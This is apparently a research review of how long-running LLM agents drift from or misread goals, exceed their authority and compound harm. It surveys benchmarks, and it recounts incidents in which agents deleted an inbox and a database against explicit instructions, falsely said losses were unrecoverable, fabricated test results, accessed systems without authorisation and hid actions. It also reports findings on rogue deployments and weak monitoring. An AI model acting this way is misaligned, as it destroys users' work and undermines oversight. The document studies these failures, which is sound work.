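Reminders at fixed times may interrupt an agent that is doing well and miss one that isn't. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (October 2026) trained a second agent to decide when to step in. After each action by the working agent, the second agent quickly judges whether intervening would change the outcome. If so, it reasons at greater length and writes guidance.

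During training, the researchers returned to a point in an earlier run, tried several interventions and let each run continue to the end. They compared the results with runs that continued from the same point without an intervention. The supervisor learned which moments mattered and which advice worked.

On seven sets of questions that required searching for information, the trained supervisor raised the average score from 42.7 to 49.4 while intervening less than once per question. An untrained supervisor added only 1.8 points. The trained supervisor also added between 5.9 and 15.8 points for three working models it had not been trained with. When it intervened as often as possible, it added 17.1 points for the model it had been trained with.

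Supervision can also make agents perform worse. In a system of five cooperating agents, an untrained supervisor that intervened at every handoff lowered the score by 7.1 points and more than doubled the number of turns. The trained supervisor raised the score by 5.3 points.

These experiments are good causal tests of whether intervention improves answers, but Shen and colleagues use "goal drift" for something milder than breaking a rule. In their main example, an agent has already found the actress it needs but wastes three more searches on the same film. The supervisor ran on a stronger model than the agent it supervised, so some of the gain may come from better advice rather than correcting drift.

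Each of these remedies restores the goal as written, including any errors in it, so pinning an instruction to close as many tickets as possible would also preserve it through every compaction.

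## Experiments on language model agents: incomplete instructions and late corrections

An instruction can be wrong before the agent starts, often because the user left something out. To study this, researchers take a task that agents can already do, delete part of the instruction, and score the agent's work against the original instruction. This way, they know exactly what the specification is missing. These experiments show how agents fill a gap, but not whether they would exploit a flawed score, because an incomplete instruction doesn't reward the agent for doing the wrong thing.

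### Deleting part of an instruction

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split instructions into pieces. Each piece described the goal (what to produce), the constraints (rules and limits), the inputs (where to find the data) or the context. They deleted one or two pieces at a time and ran agents on the resulting 285 incomplete tasks, which came from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (using software tools), TheAgentCompany (working in a simulated office) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairing real code).

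On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every complete task at least once in three attempts. It solved 61% of the tasks with one piece missing and 39% of those with two. These figures don't measure the effect of an ordinary omission, because the researchers deliberately chose many tasks that agents always failed without the missing piece. They also found that a vague phrase such as "the file" could be worse than no mention, since agents often made a confident wrong guess instead of noticing the gap.

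The type of gap matters as much as its size. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one complete and six in which the goal, context or a constraint was ambiguous or missing. They ran five models with four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its history), 20,160 runs in total. The table shows the results for missing information.

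| What was missing | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, including inputs | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents usually failed to complete the task without a goal, and a user would probably notice that. When the constraints were missing instead, agents completed as many tasks as before but broke the unstated rules nearly every time. This second failure is more dangerous over a long run because nothing prompts anyone to stop the agent. The 4.7% is partly a result of the test's design, though, since an agent can obey a rule it has never seen only through luck or general caution.

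### Supplying the missing piece later

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) varied when the agent learned the missing detail, using 84 of the tasks that Pu and colleagues had made. They first gave each agent the full instructions to see how many actions it needed. Then they gave it the incomplete version and inserted a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format" after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number of actions. For comparison, they ran agents that never received the detail. None of the agents could ask questions.

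The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on all three benchmarks, and DeepSeek V3.2 on MCP-Atlas only. With three attempts per condition, this came to 6,048 runs. The table shows how often at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

| Missing piece | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
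| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude in their summary that clarifying the goal loses nearly all its value after 10% of the run, that clarifying inputs keeps its value until about halfway, and that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Their detailed results support only part of this.

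On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10% of the way through a run raised success by 38 percentage points compared with never learning it, while learning it at 30% raised success by 10 points. For inputs, the gain fell from 13 points to 3. Both gains shrank by about three quarters, and the main difference is that learning the goal helped more to begin with. A task on MCP-Atlas takes only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% of the run means after the first or second action.

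The best evidence that a late correction can be worse than none is that agents scored 25% when they learned a missing input at 90%, compared with 33% when they never learned it, a difference of about two cases out of 28. On SWE-Bench Pro, a correction at 90% still beat no correction for every type of missing information. Some of those tasks needed only one action, so all five corrections came at the same moment, which makes timing look less important than it is. On TheAgentCompany, agents succeeded too rarely for the results to show much about timing.

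### Undoing work built on a wrong reading

The later a correction arrives, the more work an agent may have to undo. In one MCP-Atlas task, the user wanted data "suitable for spreadsheet analysis" but didn't specify CSV, a simple table format. Without clarification, all three models chose JSON, a format meant mainly for programs. An agent that learned the format 10% of the way through the task used CSV from the start. When the clarification came at the midpoint, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and when it came at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

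Correcting earlier work can introduce new errors. In an office task, agents writing a budget report learned halfway through that all figures should be in thousands. They rescaled what they had already written, and some of the resulting rounding errors and inconsistencies lowered their scores below those of agents that never learned the rule. Other early work remains useful after a correction. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records has to search the database, but it also learns how the database is organised.

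Gulati and colleagues describe this with a formula in which a correction becomes less valuable as more of the agent's actions come to depend on the missing detail. They assume that such actions can't be undone. The assumption is about right for an email the agent has sent but too pessimistic for a file it can rewrite, so here too the harm from delay depends on whether the agent can undo its actions.

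An agent works with the wrong goal until it is corrected, so this experiment gives some evidence about how harm grows with the number of steps. Success on MCP-Atlas fell by 2 points when the missing goal was supplied 10% of the way through the run, 30 points at 30% and 41 points at 70%. Most of the loss came early, and it then levelled off because further delay can't lower the score on a task that has already failed.

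Agents wasted more work when the correction came later. The researchers counted an action as wasted if it came before the correction and had no counterpart in the run with full instructions. On TheAgentCompany, agents wasted 9.6% of the actions they took before a correction 30% of the way through the run, and 21.7% before a correction at 90%. The later correction also follows three times as many actions, so the total waste is roughly seven times as large. The same calculation gives a factor of about four on MCP-Atlas. On SWE-Bench Pro, the waste rose from 4.3 actions to 10.4, a factor of 2.4. Tripling the delay therefore more than tripled the waste on two benchmarks but not on the third. These figures are rough, partly because the count treats useful exploration as waste.

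### When late corrections still work

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 165 web tasks, such as finding a route on a map or changing a product listing. They gave agents a request that was incomplete, wrong or too restrictive, then inserted the user's correction partway through the task.

Claude Opus 4.5 did better when the correction came later, succeeding on 47.3% of tasks when corrected at 20% of the run and 57.0% when corrected at 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell slightly, from 47.3% to 42.4%. Without any correction, both succeeded on about 14%, so even a very late correction helped a lot. One explanation is that a capable agent learns how a website works while pursuing the wrong request and can reuse that knowledge. Going back to an earlier page also takes little effort.

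The researchers conclude that delay harms weaker models more, but this rests on doubtful figures. They report that Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 43.6% to 24.2%. However, their results for Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical for every website at the last three positions, so at least one set was probably copied by mistake.

An agent may acknowledge a correction but still fail to use it. In one map task, the agent was comparing walking and driving times when the user changed the starting point. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported the old comparison.

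### Exceeding the user's authority

An agent can also complete a task while doing things the user never authorised. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks which emails to delete and finds that the agent has already deleted some. The user never forbade this, but expected the agent to understand that asking for advice did not give it permission to act.

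The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, define an agent's authority for each task in a "contract". It contains the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of actions that go beyond the instruction. An agent exceeds its authority if it takes any action on the list, even if the action causes no damage.

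The 286 tasks are based on 44 documented incidents and cover areas such as office work, travel and finance. Each task puts some pressure on the agent, such as a vague instruction or a shortcut that is easier than the permitted route. In 118 tasks, an attacker has planted misleading text. The software doesn't block forbidden actions. The agent can message a simulated user, who answers questions but doesn't watch what the agent does.

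Four models, each tested at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, produced 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 15.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 23.7% for GLM 5.3. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. The rate was 19.1% among runs that completed the task, so a success rate would not reveal the problem. On matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under attacks (17.6%).

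An agent that oversteps once tends to do so again in the same situation. The researchers ran 30 tasks three times each with every combination of model, reasoning effort and harness, and the agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of these sets of three runs. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of overstepping, this would have happened in about 47% of sets. The errors are therefore largely systematic, and systematic errors add up over a long run.

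Whether agents overstep more in longer runs is unknown. Zhang and colleagues limited every run to 35 turns and five minutes, and left the effect of length to future work. One result weakly suggests that length alone doesn't raise the rate. Gemini 3.8 Flash, with high reasoning effort and the OpenHands harness, reached the turn limit in 43% of its runs but overstepped in only 16.8%. However, in one of those runs it searched outside its workspace and read a private finance file.

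### Changing only the length

No published experiment seems to lengthen a task while keeping the missing information the same. The HORIZON benchmark lengthened tasks but gave agents a correct goal. Gulati and colleagues withheld information but didn't change the length of each task. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) found lower scores on longer coding tasks, but the content of those tasks also changed, so either could explain the lower scores.

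A decisive experiment might give the ticket agent a backlog of 10, 100 or 1,000 tickets and leave out one rule, such as "don't close a ticket until the customer confirms the fix". The researchers would need to hold several things constant:

- **The omission.** Every agent should lack the same rule, and longer backlogs shouldn't contain extra clues to it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) shows how to vary an omission systematically, with 32 versions of the instructions for each of 69 families of software operations tasks. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) splits one instruction into pieces and reveals them over several turns, which separates the timing of information from its amount.
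- **The difficulty of each step.** The thousandth ticket should be no harder than the tenth, or execution errors will rise with length as well.
- **The agent's view of its instructions.** If the software compacts the history only in longer runs, goal drift will add to the harm.
- **Human checks.** Nobody should correct the agent in one condition and not in another.

Length should mean the number of steps the task requires, since failures also lengthen runs, as Wang and colleagues observed. The researchers would also run agents with the complete instructions at every length and subtract:

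harm from the omission = harm with incomplete instructions − harm with complete instructions

Experiments should measure harm by the work needed to correct the errors, not by a pass rate. With unrelated tickets, harm would probably grow in proportion to their number. A second version of the experiment could make each step build on earlier ones, as when an agent designs a database and then writes programs that use it. A wrong choice at the start could then take more work to reverse with every program added, and harm might grow faster than the number of steps.

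### When an agent should ask

If a misread instruction does more harm the longer it goes uncorrected, an agent should ask early. But questions take up people's time, and an agent that asks about everything saves them little work. Pu and colleagues measured part of this trade-off by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about how available its user was. When told that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help, the agent asked 266 questions over 300 runs, and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When told that the user was very busy, it asked fewer than half as many questions (124) and gained 16.7 points, about two thirds of the larger improvement.

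Agents are poor at judging when to ask for clarification. Gulati and colleagues let three models ask freely in 300 office sessions and told them that information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models in the authority study had a similar problem. In 68.4% of the runs where an agent both overstepped and asked something, it asked only after overstepping. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest, but this doesn't prove that asking helps, since agents may ask more in tasks where the limits are easier to see.

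Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out when an agent should pause so that a person can confirm its work. In their experiment, 48 people supervised agents and repaired the agents' mistakes. Intermediate checks cut the total time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

A simplified calculation shows why the best interval lies between constant checking and none. Suppose an agent makes a mistake with probability p at each step, a check takes as long as c steps, and the agent must redo everything after the mistake. Checking every n steps adds about

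c/n + pn/2

steps of extra work for each step of the task. This is lowest when n = √(2c/p). With one mistake per thousand steps and a check that takes as long as five steps, the best interval is 100 steps, and checking and redoing together add about 10% to the work.

That calculation applies to execution errors. For a specification error, an early check is more useful, because it can catch the error before the agent has done much work based on it. But people often don't notice what they left out until they see a result, so reviewing the ticket agent's first ten tickets may reveal more than asking the manager questions in advance.

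For now, agents asking too few questions seems to be a bigger problem than agents asking too many. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people delegate work to agents, 4.2% of the failures involved an agent that took a consequential step without asking, and 1.2% involved one that asked needlessly. But people may be less likely to report a needless question. Agents can also learn to ask selectively. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) describes a system of coding agents that asked little on simple tasks and more on complex ones, and performed almost as well as agents with full instructions.

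Better timing won't help when an agent doesn't suspect that a rule exists. Huang and colleagues estimated that if users had answered the agents' questions, success would have risen by 24 points when the goal was missing but by only 3 points when the constraints were missing, because agents rarely asked about constraints. The researchers advise users to state what an agent may do and which data it may use before describing the result they want.

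## What deployed agents show

Agents don't always obey explicit limits on what they may do. In two of the best-known accidents with deployed agents, the agent acted without approval after the user had told it to get approval first.

### A deleted inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, had been trying out the open-source agent OpenClaw on her email. In February 2026 she connected it to her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent then deleted more than 200 emails (TechBriefly, 2026).

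A screenshot on programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026) shows a command labelled "Nuclear option", meant to trash every email from before 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. By 6:00 PM Yue was asking the agent what it was doing. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The word "trash" suggests she could have recovered at least some of the emails, although press accounts simply call them deleted.

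The instruction was clear, so the fault arose afterwards. Samer, in *Meta AI Safety Director's OpenClaw Agent Deletes Her Entire Inbox on Camera*, says the agent lost the instruction during context compaction. Samer's post, which links to a company that hosts OpenClaw agents, isn't a strong source, but its explanation fits the other facts. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox and gained Yue's trust. If that inbox was too small to trigger compaction, more testing on it would not have revealed the problem.

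On this account, the accident was goal drift, which depended on how much text the agent had read since it received the rule rather than on how long it had been running. Its weeks of good behaviour were therefore poor evidence that it would keep following the rule. The harm also built up unevenly, because a single command could act on a large part of the inbox.

### A deleted database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a web application with an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people create software by describing what they want. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had a standing instruction to show all proposed changes before making them. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin discovered on the ninth day of the project that the agent had deleted the live database.

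Dhaka Stream reports that the database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog, says that Lemkin ordered the freeze and later returned to the project to find the data gone. This doesn't establish when the deletion happened, so it doesn't show how long the agent had been working unsupervised.

The agent wrongly told Lemkin that nobody could undo the deletion, and he seems to have believed it at first. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covers database changes, and according to the University of Alicante post, Replit recovered the data. People may not try to undo an error if they think they can't, so an agent that gives them false information can turn a temporary loss into a permanent one.

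The deletion looks more like an execution error than goal drift. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it quoted the instruction to show changes first, which suggests that compaction hadn't removed it. Lemkin had also complained about unauthorised changes and invented data earlier in the project, so the deletion didn't come after eight days of following instructions faithfully. The agent said it had "panicked", but a language model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible explanation that may have little to do with the cause.

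The agent also reportedly fabricated test results, according to the entry for this case on the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page. Over a long run, a fabrication like this can do more harm than the original mistake because people step in later.

### Wrong goals in the incident record

Yue and Lemkin had both asked for what they wanted, and a better agent would have done it. Neither accident began with a specification error, so neither is evidence that slightly wrong goals become disastrous over long runs.

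Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models went beyond their test environments and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes incidents of this kind to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions "in pursuit of a narrow task". The second alignment problem resembles a specification error, because a narrow task leaves out nearly everything else people care about.

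OpenAI has had incidents as well. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, lists breaches of an Australian health statistics site and of American government websites, and a leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users. In each case, an agent did something its developer didn't want. To tell whether the goal was wrong, an investigator would need the instruction and a full record of the agent's actions.

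### How long agents run

Most runs are too short for errors to compound much. In Anthropic's study of its coding tool, Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, counting from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest turns grew quickly, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026 before falling somewhat.

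The rise was smooth across new model releases. Anthropic takes this as a sign that runs grew longer partly because users trusted the tool more and gave it more ambitious work. A company can therefore lengthen an agent's unsupervised runs without changing the agent, which gives any flaw in the agent's goal more time to cause damage.

New users, those with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving steps in advance to watching the agent and stepping in.

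About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. If that share also holds for experienced users, they interrupted for these reasons in roughly 3% of turns. Some of these interruptions must have fixed specification errors, but others fixed ordinary mistakes. Another 5% of interruptions changed the requirements partway through, which sets a new goal rather than correcting an error in the old one.

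The agent also stopped itself. Of these stops, 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request and 11% were to get approval. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is more encouraging than the experiments in which agents rarely asked about missing constraints, but the usage data don't show whether the agent asked at the right moments.

People supervised agents less on complex tasks. Among agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none.

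Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but a larger share of runs may include one. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one, and an agent that took 1,000 would take about eight. In reality, some agents take many and others take none, and most irreversible actions are harmless.

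These figures describe early 2026. Models can now complete much longer tasks, so the longest runs have probably lengthened too.

### Agents that exceed their task

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). People had expected the model to be especially good at working without human assistance (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

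These two facts may be connected. In a statement quoted by Kobie, Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and "avoiding laziness" when the work becomes difficult. An agent has to get past some obstacles to finish a long task, but if it always looks for a way around them, it will sometimes do something it isn't permitted to do. Training an agent to persist over long tasks could therefore make it more likely to overstep.

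Longer tasks also contain more obstacles, and so give an agent more chances to overstep. If one unauthorised action gave the agent access that made the next one easier, the number of such actions would grow faster than the length of the task. Checking this would require measuring how often agents overstep in runs of different lengths, which Zhang and colleagues' study of exceeded authority didn't do.

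The deception also matters for long runs. According to Kobie, the model did not tell people about actions it had or hadn't taken. A manager who relies on the model's reports will find errors later, so even an error that causes the same loss at every step will do more total damage.

An agent given a sound but vague instruction may have to decide what counts as success, and it can choose a flawed proxy. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that the model occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a separate, open-ended research task, the model also chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. METR's summary doesn't cover how this choice affected the rest of the run, but once an agent has chosen a bad measure, all its later work is likely to serve it.

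### Low risk because of limited ability

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misaligned goals. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, points out that the company rates this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low but gave a different reason, relying mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that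 Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

For long runs, the reason an agent is rated safe matters more than the rating. Letting an agent work for longer doesn't make it dangerous if it is safe because its goal is right, but if it is safe because it can't yet carry out a long and harmful plan, that protection weakens as it gets better at long tasks, even if its goal stays the same. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

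The review is careful but narrow. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part, though it made no redactions. The review is also about catastrophe, so it provides little evidence about small losses that accumulate in ordinary work.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents couldn't have made these deployments highly robust, but expected this to change substantially within months.

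The terms of that exercise limit what outsiders can learn from it. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. Companies could also remove private details, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not important to the conclusions.

### Why incidents don't give a rate

The deletion of Yue's inbox became famous largely because of her job. Fortune (2026) describes her as the most talked-about person at Meta for a day. Public incidents also tend to involve sudden, visible damage. A support agent that closes a few extra tickets unsolved every day is unlikely to attract public attention, and its employer may count it as a success. The incident record therefore probably misses specification errors that grow slowly.

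Incident reporting also leaves out nearly all the runs in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic's economic researchers sampled about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people and report that users average 20 hours a week with the tool. At that rate, the people in this sample would use it for 4.7 million hours a week. A few dozen alarming stories a year could be consistent with a very low rate of harm, or with a high rate that people seldom report.

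Even a complete list of accidents wouldn't show whether longer runs are more dangerous per step. Suppose 80 out of 100 accidents happen in runs of more than 1,000 steps. If those runs contain 80% of all the steps that agents take, each step carries the same risk in long and short runs. If they contain 40%, a step in a long run is six times as risky as one in a short run. If they contain 95%, it is about a fifth as risky.

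The rate of unauthorised access that Anthropic found depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. The company first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the first scan had missed, and widened the search to about 481 million, for a rate of one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,600 times lower, mainly because the wider search included many transcripts from ordinary training and testing. Neither is a rate per step, because transcripts vary widely in length.

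Basic facts in incident reports can be unreliable too. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in its incident monitor, records "permanent data loss", but the company restored the data. Anyone using the monitor to estimate harm would count this temporary loss as permanent.

### Logs that would give a rate

To measure how harm depends on run length, researchers would need records from a random sample of runs, including those that looked successful.

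| What to record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The instruction, any later corrections, and what the user says they wanted | Whether a harmful step followed a flawed goal or departed from a correct one |
| What the agent could see at each step, including every compaction | Whether a rule had disappeared before the agent broke it |
| Every action in order, and whether anyone can undo it | The length of the run in steps, and how much of the harm is permanent |
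| Every approval, question and interruption | The length of each unsupervised run |
| When each harmful action happened and when somebody noticed | How long the error had to spread |
| The work needed to repair the damage, including damage after the run | The amount of harm, in a single unit |
| Why the run ended | Whether people stopped the worst runs early |

Researchers could then calculate

harm rate at step t = total harm caused by actions at step t / number of runs that reached step t

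If this rate rises with t, harm is compounding. Researchers would calculate it separately for specification errors, execution errors and drift.

The last row of the table guards against a misleading result. People tend to stop runs that are going badly, so the runs that reach step 1,000 are mostly the ones that went well. The harm rate could then appear to fall with length even if agents become no safer as they work. People may also choose easy tasks to leave unsupervised. Randomly varying how often someone checks on otherwise similar tasks would remove the second problem.

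The sample would have to be large. Suppose one step in 10,000 does some harm. Estimating that rate to within about 20% requires around 100 harmful steps, or a million steps in all. Finding out whether steps 901 to 1,000 are riskier than the first hundred is harder. Each run has only a 1% chance of a harmful step in each range, so researchers would need about 10,000 runs that reach step 1,000. If runs of that length are as rare as 45-minute turns were in early 2026, about one in a thousand, researchers would have to search through ten million runs to find enough.

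A developer could attempt this with its own products. Anthropic, for example, can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish. Judging harm is harder because, to protect privacy, Anthropic's researchers have a model classify the data and can't inspect the conversations by hand. Recognising a specification error also requires knowing what the user wanted, and often only the user knows that.
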